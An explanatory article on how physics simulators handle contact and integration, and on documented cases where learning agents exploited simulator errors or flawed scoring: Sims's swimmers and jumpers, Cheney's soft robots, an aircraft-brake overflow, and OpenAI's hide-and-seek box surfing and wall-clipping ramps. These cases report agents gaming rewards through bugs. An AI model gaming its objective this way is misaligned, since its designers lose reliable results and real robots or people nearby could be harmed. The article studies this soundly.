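# Novelty-Seeking Agents, Physics Simulator Exploits and Their Consequences for Real Robots

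## Physics simulators, contact and rewards for novelty

A novelty-seeking agent is a computer program that earns reward for doing something it has not done before. Researchers build such agents because many skills are hard to discover by chance. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so it learns almost nothing from a reward for doing so, while a reward for new experience at least keeps it trying things. Most of this training happens in a physics simulator, software that computes the motion of bodies in small time steps from forces, joints and contacts. Simulated robots are cheap, don't break and can be run by the thousand.

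Simulators also contain errors, and agents find them. Simulated bodies have shot into the air, passed through solid parts and gained energy from nothing. A real robot obeys the laws of physics, so the same agent cannot do any of this on hardware. It might do something harmless instead, or it might hit the table hard enough to break a finger.

A robot arm might be at a table with a box on it before anyone has specified what it should do with the box.

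### The simulation loop

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical simulator into three routines, which handle the dynamics of the bodies, collision detection and contact. Its first example is a two-link arm pushing a loose box. At any moment, the simulator stores the angles of the arm's joints, the position and orientation of the box, and how fast all of these are changing.

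To advance by one time step, the software first works out how the arm and the box would accelerate if nothing touched anything. Collision detection then compares the shapes. For each pair of nearby surfaces it returns a signed distance *d* (positive for a gap, negative for an overlap), a point on each surface and the direction that separates them. The contact routine computes a force *f* at those points. Everything meets in one equation:

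M·a + b = u + Jᵀ·f

Here M is the inertia of the whole system, a the acceleration, b the effect of gravity and rotation, and u the torque from the motors. J is a matrix that translates between motion at the joints and motion at the contact points. The last job is integration, which turns the acceleration into new speeds and the speeds into new positions over a time step Δt:

v⁺ = v + a·Δt
q⁺ = q + v⁺·Δt

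The second line uses the new speed instead of the old one, and then the loop starts again. *Computation*, the technical chapter in the documentation of MuJoCo, a widely used engine, calls using the new speed "strictly better".

Simulation step sizes vary widely. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* gives a sample configuration for an arm picking up a cube, with steps of 1/120 of a second, each split in two. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) simulated a fruit fly in steps of 1/10,000 of a second, and their agent chose a new action once every 1,000 steps.

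The simulator computes the positions of bodies only at separate time steps. A gripper moving at 1 metre per second covers about 8 mm in a step of 1/120 of a second, so it can be just clear of the box at one step and about 8 mm inside it at the next. This overlap of two bodies that should only touch is called penetration. Clipping occurs when a simulated body passes into or through another that should have stopped it. For example, a gripper may be in front of a 3 mm sheet of cardboard at one step and behind it at the next, and the engine will not register a collision unless it also checks the path in between.

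### Why contact is the hard part

Contact is harder to simulate than an arm swinging through empty air because the real process is so detailed. A table holds up a box because their atoms repel each other at close range, and the box resists sliding because microscopic bumps on the two surfaces stick and interlock. Beker and colleagues say that simulating this directly is intractable at the scale of a robot. Physics engines instead imitate the two visible effects by keeping surfaces from passing through each other and making sliding lose energy.

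The ideal rule for the first effect is an either-or. There can be a gap d between the gripper and the box, or a pushing force fₙ, but never both:

d ≥ 0, fₙ ≥ 0, d·fₙ = 0

The usual rule for the second, Coulomb friction, limits the sideways force fₜ to a fixed multiple μ of the pushing force:

‖fₜ‖ ≤ μ·fₙ

Below the limit the box sticks to the table. At the limit it slides, and friction points straight against the motion.

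Both rules act like switches, which makes them hard to simulate. The force between the gripper and the box is zero until they touch, and then it is whatever is needed to keep them from overlapping. The equations therefore change form every time a contact begins or ends. They may also lack a unique answer, since a rigid box can spread its weight over four corners in many ways that all balance. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and the simulators used to train them, describes a textbook case in which a rod sliding on rough ground has no consistent solution in some configurations and more than one in others. According to MuJoCo's documentation, solving the standard hard-contact formulation with friction is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in the worst case. Every physics engine therefore simplifies the contact problem in some way.

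The geometry also introduces errors, which a better force calculation cannot correct. Beker and colleagues cite a benchmark of eight methods for choosing contact points, in which no method gave correct contact information in every test.

How much the choice of contact model matters depends on the task. Abuelsamen reports that it hardly changes the result for a four-legged robot walking on flat ground. A hand holding an object is far more sensitive, because it maintains many contacts at once with something much lighter than itself. In one test the survey describes, MuJoCo's developers closed a simulated hand around a capsule in four engines and looked for the largest time step at which the hand kept its grip. That time step differed by a factor of 500 across the engines. MuJoCo performed best, but this result calls for a little caution because its own developers ran the test.

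### How engines approximate contact

The simplest approximation is a stiff spring. When the box overlaps the table, a force pushes it out in proportion to the depth, and a damper slows it. A 1 kg box on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre comes to rest about 1 mm inside the table. A stiffer spring reduces the overlap but needs a smaller time step to keep the simulation stable. MuJoCo's documentation attributes the instability to the spring force depending only on position and speed. Because the force is calculated without the other forces on the box, each step starts by correcting the error from the previous one.

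A second family keeps the either-or rule and solves for forces that leave no overlap at the end of the step. Abuelsamen puts Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART in this family. These engines simplify friction by replacing the round cone of allowed forces with a pyramid, which biases friction towards the pyramid's corners. Their solvers are iterative and may stop early. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) reports that Bullet's solver can return an intermediate result when it reaches its maximum number of iterations.

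MuJoCo relaxes the rule that rigid bodies cannot overlap and push on each other only when they touch. This makes its contact problem convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a second-best answer. However, a loaded contact keeps some overlap, and a sliding box can feel a push while it is still slightly above the table. The convex solver in Drake, an engine that the Toyota Research Institute develops, has both errors. Beker and colleagues list lift-off and creep among the artefacts of such relaxations. MuJoCo's developers, however, argue that hard and soft contact are both approximations of reality because real materials deform. That argument seems fair for a rubber fingertip but less convincing for a steel box on a steel table.

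Some overlap gets through with any method, and the engine has to correct it. Removing an overlap of depth |d| in a single step requires a separating speed of |d|/Δt. An overlap of 5 mm and a step of one millisecond give 5 metres per second, and a box leaving the table at that speed would rise about 1.3 metres if only gravity slowed it afterwards. Engines therefore usually spread the correction over several steps. ODE and Bullet have a setting for the fraction of the overlap to remove per step, and a value of one half aims to halve the overlap each time.

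MuJoCo corrects overlap between bodies with a damped spring, whose time constant is 0.02 seconds by default according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* follows the same convention, under which the overlap fades without overshoot. An integration method that MuJoCo gained in September 2026 has a default safeguard for contact springs that are too stiff for the time step and would rebound on impact. It replaces them with the stiffest spring that would not rebound. Beker and colleagues describe overlap correction in general as engineering design with empirical justification. Abuelsamen similarly notes that whoever sets the stiffness determines how far the bodies sink into each other.

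A tool's name doesn't always identify the contact solver an experiment used. *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, by Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues, distinguishes the physics engine, which computes motion and contact, from the framework that adds robots, sensors and tasks. *Alloy* (2026), a paper on a newer engine, treats MuJoCo as the reference for robots in contact and lists MuJoCo Warp (its version for graphics processors), Isaac Lab, ManiSkill3, Newton and Genesis among the tools for robot learning. Newton, an open-source engine from Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA that the Linux Foundation (2025) accepted as a project, contains several contact solvers. Abuelsamen warns that an experiment that reports "Isaac Lab" may have run on PhysX or on MuJoCo's softened contacts, which make different errors.

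### Objectives: task rewards, novelty and curiosity

The arm still needs a goal. A task reward rewards the agent for an outcome the designer wants, such as a box close to a mark on the table. The agent then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward over time. The designer has chosen where the box should end up, but not how the agent gets it there.

Novelty search removes the mark. The designer picks a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers by which the search compares behaviours, such as the final position of the box. The search keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and scores each new behaviour x by its mean distance to the k most similar ones:

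novelty(x) = (1/k) · [dist(b(x), b₁) + … + dist(b(x), bₖ)]

Here b(x) is the descriptor of x, and b₁ to bₖ are its nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population. If the descriptor is the box's final distance from its starting place, k is 3, and earlier attempts left the box at 0, 2, 4 and 5 cm, then a push that leaves it at 6 cm scores (1 + 2 + 4)/3, or about 2.3. A push that sends it 100 cm away scores about 96. Novelty search favours outcomes whose descriptors are far from those of all earlier outcomes, and the score doesn't depend on how the box got there.

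In *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories*, Morel, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of search using k = 15 and simulated arms with an object on a table. One of their descriptors was the object's final position. Others were the gripper's orientation halfway through the movement, and its position and orientation when it first touched the object. The choice of descriptor matters because an arm that waves about without touching the object scores nothing on the object's final position, but could score well on a descriptor of the arm's pose.

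Quality-diversity search puts a measure of quality back in. MAP-Elites, its best-known form, divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps one behaviour per cell:

elite(c) = the behaviour with the highest quality among those whose descriptor falls in cell c

If the cells are squares of the tabletop and quality means low energy use, the result is a collection of low-energy pushes, one for each square the box can reach. The search selects for a good way of producing each outcome, including outcomes nobody needs.

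An agent computes curiosity rewards itself, from how new, unpredictable or informative each moment is, and receives them during the behaviour, not only at the end. Kutscher and colleagues trained their simulated fly with no task reward, only 20 rewards that the agent computed itself. Three of these rewards matter most for robots.

The first is prediction error. A learned model f predicts what the agent's sensors will show after action a, and the agent earns the squared error:

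r = (η/2) · ‖f(g(s), a) − g(s′)‖²

Here s and s′ are the sensor readings before and after the action, g is a network that compresses them, and η is a scale factor. This reward favours events that the model predicts badly. Gentle pushes soon stop producing reward because the model learns to predict them, but a box that tumbles off a corner and lands on a different face each time can keep producing reward for as long as the model fails to predict the landing.

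Random network distillation leaves the action out. A network h with random weights, which never change, turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network p learns to reproduce those numbers on the states that the agent visits:

r = ‖p(s) − h(s)‖²

The copy is accurate for states the agent has visited often and inaccurate elsewhere, so the reward favours states unlike those already visited. A box standing on its edge would be one such state, even if its next movement were easy to predict.

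Ensemble disagreement uses several predictive models, five in the fly study, each trained on a different sample of the same experience:

r = variance of f₁(s, a), …, f₅(s, a), averaged over the predicted features

The disagreement reward favours actions whose consequences the five models still predict differently. It differs from a prediction-error reward when the outcome is truly random. After training on enough examples of tumbling boxes, all five models should converge on the same average forecast, so the reward fades even though each individual forecast is still wrong.

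Some rewards in the fly study closely resemble novelty search. One of them, Active Pretraining, is based on the mean distance from the current state to its 16 nearest neighbours in a memory of earlier states. Novelty search uses much the same calculation but compares whole behaviours instead of single moments.

None of these formulas has a term for physical plausibility or damage. Researchers add such limits separately. Morel and colleagues did not count a grasp as successful if the gripper and the object overlapped unrealistically, and Kutscher and colleagues ended an episode early when a physics error occurred.

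### Simulator exploits, the reality gap and transfer

A simulator exploit is behaviour that depends on an error or simplification in the simulated physics and could not occur in the same way in reality. For example, the arm might press the box down into the tabletop until the overlap correction throws it at the ceiling. Hooking a finger under the box and flicking it across the room may look absurd, and nobody asked for it, but it is not an exploit if a real arm's motors are strong enough to do the same. Many cases fall in between, such as a long slide that works only because the simulated table has less friction than the real one.

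We can judge whether a behaviour is an exploit from the physics, but we need to know the agent's reward to tell whether it sought novelty. An agent that earns task reward for getting a box onto the mark will also use the overlap correction if that happens to drop the box there, so we can't tell from a story about a flying box which kind of agent was involved.

The reality gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the physical robot does. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the part that concerns motion as an average over states s and actions a:

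G = average of D( T_sim(s, a), T_real(s, a) )

T_sim and T_real give the next state, or the probabilities of possible next states, in the simulator and in reality, and D measures how far apart they are. If the same push moves the simulated box 30 cm and the real one 24 cm, the 6 cm difference is part of the gap. Contact is only one source of the gap, since real motors also respond late, joints have play in them and battery voltage drops under load. Still, *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison of the main contact methods, found that some common approximations "can severely widen the reality gap". Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that behaviour that succeeds by exploiting a simulator's corner cases can be dangerous to the robot and to people nearby.

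They distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a behaviour's score in simulation and its score in reality. There can be a reality gap without a performance gap. For example, if the task is only to push the box off the near half of the table, a push of 24 cm may score as well as one of 30 cm.

For a collection of behaviours, the more convenient measure is the transfer rate, the share of behaviours successful in simulation that also succeed on the real robot. If 200 ways of lifting the box work in simulation and 120 of them work on the real arm, the rate is 60%. The rate can vary widely with the quality of the simulator. In one study that Abuelsamen cites, the best-fitted simulated model led to 8 successful real grasps out of 10, and the worst-fitted led to none. The rate is seriously limited as a measure of breakage because it doesn't record how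 failures happened. A gripper that closes on empty air and a gripper that rams the tabletop both count as one failure.

Domain randomisation, a common way to raise the transfer rate, varies simulated properties during training so that only robust behaviours succeed. Brown and colleagues list surface friction, the robot's mass distribution, ground roughness and random outside pushes as the usual candidates. For the arm, this could mean a box that is slippery in one episode and heavy in the next. Aljalbout and colleagues class the technique among those that overcome the gap rather than shrink it, because the simulator itself gets no more accurate. But every episode normally runs on the same contact solver with the same time step, so a trick that depends on how the engine corrects overlap may well survive the variation.

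## Recorded cases of agents exploiting simulated physics

Most of the well-known stories about agents and faulty physics come from two collections of anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains the older ones, all from evolutionary search. In evolutionary search, a program tests a population of designs, keeps the ones with the best scores and fills the next generation with altered copies of them. Lehman's team sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked 32 anecdotes. The contributors of those anecdotes became co-authors. They include Karl Sims, whose simulated creatures are probably the most famous case.

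*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) is a sequel to the earlier collection and covers other parts of machine learning. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts by the researchers involved, and the rest come from papers, blog posts and interviews. It mostly leaves out staged tests, where someone builds a scenario to find out whether a model will misbehave. Clune and Lehman worked on both collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

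First-hand accounts are good evidence that something happened, but both collections sort their stories by how the researchers were surprised, which doesn't always show whether the physics was wrong. For example, Sims scored simulated land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like crawling, but he got tall, stiff towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep going. A real tower also picks up speed as it falls, so the flaw was in the scoring, not the physics. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

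Peter Krcah later had the same problem with jumping. He scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The search produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot high into the air, scoring nearly ten times better than the creatures that really jumped. Lehman and colleagues think such mismatches between the score and the intention are probably the most common surprise in their field. They are easy to confuse with simulator exploits because both look absurd on video.

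### Free energy from integration and contact

Some of Sims's simulated swimmers depended on false physics. He built creatures from connected blocks, evolved their shapes and controllers together, and rewarded swimming speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used simple Euler integration, which worked for ordinary motion but could accumulate errors when motion was faster. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and, because of these errors, shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

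A little algebra shows why the twitching had to be fast. The textbook Euler method moves a body using its old speed. For a part that swings like a mass on a spring, with angular frequency ω, each time step Δt then multiplies the energy E by a fixed factor:

E⁺ = (1 + ω²·Δt²)·E

The extra energy has no physical source. With steps of 1/100 of a second, in one second a part that swings once every two seconds gains about 10% more energy, and a part that swings five times a second reaches about 12,000 times its starting energy. These numbers are only illustrative, since Sims's creatures had motors and water resistance, but the effect grows very steeply with speed. Small parts were probably the best to twitch because motor strength in his simulation scaled with a part's cross-section, while mass scaled with its volume. Most engines now move the body at its new speed, which removes this steady growth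 as long as the time step is short enough.

Sims rewarded his jumping creatures for height above the ground, and they exploited a different error, in the code for detecting and resolving collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw the whole creature into the air. In reality the two parts would push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the collision could not lift the creature.

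Lehman and colleagues report that patches stopped both tricks, but they do not describe the patches. As published, the simulator estimated its integration error and adjusted the time step to match. It also shortened the step whenever new overlaps between bodies exceeded a set tolerance. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) points to a film reel of outtakes that shows creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

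Nick Cheney's team evolved the bodies of robots made of soft cells to move across the ground. To save computing time, their software gave robots with many cells smaller time steps, on the assumption that they would be less stable, and gave robots with few cells larger ones. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells could sink into the ground between two steps before the software detected a collision. The engine then pushed these cells back out, and the energy from the pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly along.

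The size of the step matters a great deal here. Suppose the engine corrects overlap with a spring of stiffness k. Such a spring normally slows a body on the way in and gives the same energy back on the way out. But a cell moving at speed v can already be v·Δt deep when the spring first acts, and nothing has slowed it down. The spring then returns energy that it never took in, up to

E_free = ½·k·(v·Δt)²

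Doubling the time step can therefore quadruple the free energy. To fix this, Cheney's team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum body size and introduced a new rule for the time step. The exploit needed an unusual set-up in which the robot's shape controlled the accuracy of the physics. An arm with a fixed body and a fixed time step cannot alter the accuracy this way, although it can still hit a surface fast enough to be deep inside it at the next step.

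*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a related problem that Taylor and Massey met when they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000. They used the commercial engine MathEngine, rewarded movement, and ran the physics in steps of 0.05 seconds. Creatures sometimes evolved movements that needed larger forces and speeds than the engine could handle at that step size. The contact and joint solver then failed to reach a solution, the integration produced wrong speeds, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

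To fix this, Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and abandoned any creature that caused too many. They also checked for bodies that had blown apart. They don't report that exploding ever earned a high score. It might have, since they rewarded movement, but they stopped those trials too early to tell. From their experience with other engines, they expected that any evolutionary search would almost inevitably run into such weaknesses.

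### Errors in other parts of the software

In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design the control software for a brake that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums that hold the cable back. Feldt wanted a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot. The search found nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made him suspicious.

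The solutions braked the aircraft with a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force means no stress, which earned a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, but they say the work led to ideas about using evolutionary search to test software. This seems to me the most worrying of the old cases for real machines, because a brake that applies the largest force it can might tear the aircraft apart, whereas a creature that twitches in a real pond just won't go anywhere.

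The developers of NERO, a video game in which players train a squad of robots, found a more harmless bug. Players put up walls so that their robots would learn to walk around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known fault in the Torque game engine. After the developers fixed the fault, the robots went back to walking around the walls.

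An agent can also exploit a simulator that nobody programmed by hand. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what happens next in the shooting game Doom, then trained an agent inside those predictions. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing, which does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such an agent usually fails in the real game because it enters situations unlike those the network learned from.

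All of these agents earned a task reward, and none of them sought novelty. The simulator's errors were useful to them only because exploiting those errors raised a predefined score.

### Hide-and-seek, with and without curiosity

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena built on MuJoCo, with boxes and ramps that the agents could grab, move and lock in place. The hiders earned +1 when they were all out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers had to stand still for a while at the start. Neither team earned anything for touching objects.

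The teams went through six phases of strategy, each a response to the previous one. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and hiders learned to lock the ramps. The seekers then moved a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter.

Dharna and colleagues describe this "box surfing" as a bug in the physics simulator. According to the OpenAI explanation they quote, the agents moved because the software applied a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore hold on and drag itself and the box along together. A person standing on a cart can't do that, because pushing themselves forwards would push the cart backwards. A robot with propellers could do something similar in reality, because it would push against the air. The behaviour is a simulator exploit,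 but the fault lies in the rule for movement, and a perfect contact solver would not have stopped it. The hiders countered it without a programmer's help by learning to lock the boxes in place first.

The hiders found a real contact error. If they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, it clipped through the wall, and the seekers could no longer use it. OpenAI attributed this to MuJoCo's contact physics without explaining the mechanism. A plausible guess is that the push forced the ramp so deep into the wall that the nearest way out was on the far side, so the engine corrected the overlap by moving the ramp that way. Dharna and colleagues do not mention a fix.

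Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists another trick from the same project, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upwards. This also sounds like an overlap correction, although a short news item is weak evidence for the cause. The list also includes hiders who grabbed a box and ran away with it forever. That required no false physics, because early versions of the arena had no edge. The researchers later added walls and a penalty for going too far outside.

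In the same study, Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this arena on curiosity rewards, with no game to win, a comparison that popular accounts usually leave out. Their main method was count-based exploration, which gives an agent more reward for reaching states it has visited less often. The designer has to decide what the state includes, as with a behaviour descriptor in novelty search.

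When the state contained only the positions of the boxes on the floor, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When the state included more, such as the boxes' rotation and speed or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents moved less and the boxes moved much less. This makes sense because an agent rewarded for any new combination of numbers can find many without touching a box. Random network distillation, a curiosity reward that compares a trained network with a fixed random one, did slightly better than counting when the state included everything. In its post on the project, OpenAI describes the curious agents as moving objects in a "seemingly undirected fashion".

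The study reports no physics exploit by these curious agents, which I think is mildly surprising. A box pushed through a wall would be in a new position, so the simplest version of the reward should have strongly encouraged pushing one through. Still, the comparison is weak evidence that curious agents don't exploit such errors. The researchers were measuring how much the agents and boxes moved, not looking for faults in the physics. The hide-and-seek agents also had opponents who kept making easy strategies useless, and box surfing emerged only in the fifth of their six phases. An agent without that pressure may never learn to push a ramp precisely enough to get it through a corner.

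### Searches for many different behaviours

The next three cases come from quality-diversity search, which sits between task reward and pure novelty.

A team led by Ecarlat used MAP-Elites with a simulated robot arm, a table and a small box. They wanted controllers that would move the box to as many different places as possible. The search found ways to push the box, grasp it and even throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected only clumsy pushing.

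The arm grasped the box anyway. It pushed the box towards its own base, moved the gripper in closer, and then swept quickly across the table. The impact forced the fingers apart, leaving the box held between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

Lehman and colleagues list this case under "unintended debugging", next to Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots, but I don't think it belongs there. They report no error in the simulated physics, and a box that hits two closed fingers hard enough can push them apart in reality too. However, simulated fingers might swing open freely once their motor is off, while the gears in a real gripper could hold them shut, or break. The behaviour is therefore physically plausible for a simplified gripper, but whether it would work on a particular robot depends on how that robot's fingers are built. The researchers had no false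 force to fix, so to enforce the restriction they intended, they would have needed a gripper that no impact could open.

The collection has a very similar case with a task reward. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, which had to reach a point in the air. A change to the simulator introduced a bug that disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn towards distant targets, and the search took five times as long. The arm reached them by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back, which turned the whole robot a little, and repeating this until it arrived. This behaviour used inertia to work around the bug rather than exploit it. The fast whipping would put some load on a real elbow joint.

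In 2015, Antoine Cully's team wanted a large stock of different gaits for a six-legged robot, so that if it was damaged it could quickly find one that still worked. They used the MAP-Elites algorithm to search for the fastest gait for every combination of six numbers, each the share of time that one foot spent on the ground. The team thought no gait could have all six numbers at zero, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air.

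Nothing in this account suggests that the simulated physics was wrong, since a robot with rigid legs can push off with its elbows. The scoring did help, though. The team ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure the steady gait, so any foot contact before or during the flip could go uncounted. The flip would be a fall for a real robot, and neither the speed score nor the foot-contact measurements penalized a hard landing. The team had no error to fix, because the strange gait met the criteria they had set.

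Sumeet Batra's team had a similar surprise with a simulated humanoid in 2024. Walking tasks usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a minimum height, which saves computing time and keeps the agent from learning from long stretches of thrashing on the floor. The researchers removed this limit to see what would happen. Their algorithm, PPGA, also looked for gaits with every possible share of foot contact, and they too assumed that zero was impossible. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands held up and its feet almost never touching the ground.

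Dharna and colleagues describe PPGA as based on novelty search and say that it explores gaits regardless of how well they score at first. But PPGA is a quality-diversity method, so walking performance still counts and this isn't a case of pure novelty seeking. Dharna and colleagues also say that the agents in both the hide-and-seek and humanoid cases exploited bugs in the physics engine. That is true of the ramps in hide-and-seek, but for the humanoid, Batra's team reports only a missing rule about height, not a bug. Sliding on the hips is physically possible. The speed may be less realistic, because the team describes the motion as similar to gliding, and a real robot's casing could grip the floor much harder than the simulated hips did. Restoring the height limit would remove the behaviour.

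In both walking cases, the odd behaviour came from a region of the descriptor space that the researchers had included without expecting to find a solution there. Selecting only for speed would give no reason to keep a slow elbow-walking gait once the search had found a fast ordinary one. Searching for diversity does turn up strange behaviour in this way, but the behaviour in these examples was not physically impossible.

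### Novelty or curiosity alone

Clear cases of an agent finding physics errors with only a novelty or curiosity reward are much harder to find. The purest novelty case in either collection involves no contact physics. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game *Pokémon Red*, and his first reward was for seeing a screen different enough from all the earlier ones in the agent's memory.

At first this worked well, and the agent left its starting room and went outdoors. Then it stopped in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. The moving elements kept combining into new pictures, so the agent got more reward by standing there than by travelling. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the map. The game ran correctly throughout, but its animation gave the agent an easy and endless source of novelty.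 A simulated body that jitters on a bad contact could perhaps provide the same thing.

The early end to an episode in Kutscher's fly study and the overlap filter in Morel's search for grasps, both described earlier, come closer to checking the physics. People tend to write such checks after seeing the problem, although they may also write them as a precaution. The checks also keep errors out of the record, because an error that ends the episode or fails the filter doesn't develop into a finished behaviour that someone can film and submit to a collection.

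Sims-style creatures evolved under a novelty reward would be a natural place to look for more cases. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, by Lehman and Stanley, uses novelty search in this setting to increase variety among the creatures, not to address simulator errors. Evolved creatures tend to converge on whichever body type is easiest to improve, and a reward for being different can counteract this. The same reward would presumably favour a creature that a collision bug had thrown across the arena, if the chosen descriptor recorded something that the throw changed.

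### The cases by objective and error

| Case | What the agent earned reward for | Error in the simulation | False physics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Task: swimming speed | Integration | Yes |
| Self-launching jumpers | Task: height | Collision response | Yes |
| Drifting soft robots | Task: moving across the ground | Large time step, ground penetration | Yes |
| Aircraft brake | Task: gentle stop | Number overflow | Yes |
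| Ramps through walls | Task: staying hidden | Contact | Yes |
| Box surfing | Task: seeing the hiders | Movement force with no reaction | Yes |
| Forced-open gripper | Diversity: box positions | None reported | Uncertain |
| Elbow-walking hexapod | Diversity and speed | None reported | Probably not |
| Hip-sliding humanoid | Diversity and walking | None reported | Probably not |
| Curious agents in the hide-and-seek arena | Novelty only | None reported | None reported |

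The six clear physics errors in the table all came from agents with a task reward, but these anecdotes can't show that task rewards are the more dangerous kind. Lehman's team called their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and the sequel was also a search for surprises. Researchers don't submit the many runs in which a creature swam normally, and without the total number of runs, we can't calculate how often either kind of agent exploits physics errors.

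Some cases may also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. A researcher who sees a creature fly off the screen fixes the bug, starts again and may never mention it. They suggest surveying researchers on how often they experience such surprises. This would be better than a collection of stories, though it would still depend on what people remember and choose to call surprising.

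Another problem with comparing objectives by their recorded cases is that far more people probably train agents on tasks than on novelty alone. If 1% of 1,000 task-reward projects and 4% of 50 novelty projects found a physics error, there would be ten reports from the first group and two from the second, even though each novelty project was four times as likely to find one.

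## Why a reward for novelty leads to contact errors

The recorded cases are not enough to determine whether novelty-seeking agents use faulty physics more often than agents with a task. But the mechanism that would lead them to do so is simple enough to work out on paper using one falling body.

### A bounce that creates energy

A 1 kg body hits the floor at 5 m/s. The simulator treats the floor as an undamped spring with a stiffness k of 10,000 newtons per metre, and its time step is 10 ms. The body travels 5 cm per step, so in the worst case it just touches the surface at one step and is 5 cm inside the floor at the next, when the spring first acts. The calculation ignores gravity during contact because the body weighs only about 10 newtons, while the spring exerts hundreds.

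A real spring this stiff would bring the body to rest at a depth of 5 cm and then push it back out at 5 m/s. If no energy were lost, the body would rise v²/2g, or about 1.3 m. The simulated body is at the same depth but hasn't slowed down at all. It still has its 12.5 joules of kinetic energy, and the compressed spring holds another 12.5 joules, so the total is already twice what it should be.

Explicit Euler integration then moves the body using its old speed:

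v⁺ = v + (k·depth/m)·Δt
x⁺ = x + v·Δt

At a depth of 5 cm, the force is 500 newtons, which slows the body from 5 m/s to zero in one 10 ms step. The position update still uses the old downward speed of 5 m/s, so the body sinks another 5 cm. The force there is 1,000 newtons, and it acts for two full steps because the body starts the first one at zero speed and so doesn't move during it.

| Explicit Euler, 10 ms | Height | Speed (up is positive) | Spring force | Total energy |
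|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact detected | −5 cm | −5 m/s | 500 N | 25 J |
| After 1 step | −10 cm | 0 m/s | 1,000 N | 50 J |
| After 2 steps | −10 cm | +10 m/s | 1,000 N | 100 J |
| After 3 steps | 0 cm | +20 m/s | 0 N | 200 J |

The body leaves the floor at 20 m/s, fast enough to rise about 20 m. Its energy doubles at every step, and it ends with 16 times its original energy. One doubling comes from the penetration, as with Cheney's small soft robots. The other three come from the integration, which multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²·Δt² at each step, where ω is √(k/m), or 100 per second. This growth factor, which is also behind Sims's twitching swimmers, equals 2 here.

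A shorter time step shrinks both errors. At 1 ms the body can be at most 5 mm deep when the spring first acts, which adds only 0.125 joules, and each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. But the contact now lasts 31 steps, which together multiply the energy by 1.01³¹, or about 1.36. The body leaves at about 5.9 m/s and rises roughly 1.75 m, which is still more than a third too high.

Semi-implicit Euler, which moves the body at its new speed, is much more accurate even at 10 ms. The first step stops the body, so it stays 5 cm below the surface. The second step gives it an upward speed of 5 m/s, which carries it exactly to the surface. It leaves at that speed and rises 1.3 m, as a real body would.

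That perfect answer is partly luck. With a stiffness of 15,000 newtons per metre and everything else unchanged, the first step changes the speed from −5 to +2.5 m/s and lifts the body to a depth of 2.5 cm. The second step adds 3.75 m/s, so the body leaves the floor at 6.25 m/s and rises 2 m. If the body starts its fall 3 cm higher, it is only 2 cm deep when the spring first acts, and it leaves at 4 m/s and rises 0.8 m. The height of the bounce depends on how the steps line up with the impact, because the simulator applies each force for a whole step even if the body leaves the floor halfway through. An agent that can control its starting height to within a few centimetres can therefore choose an alignment that gives a higher bounce.

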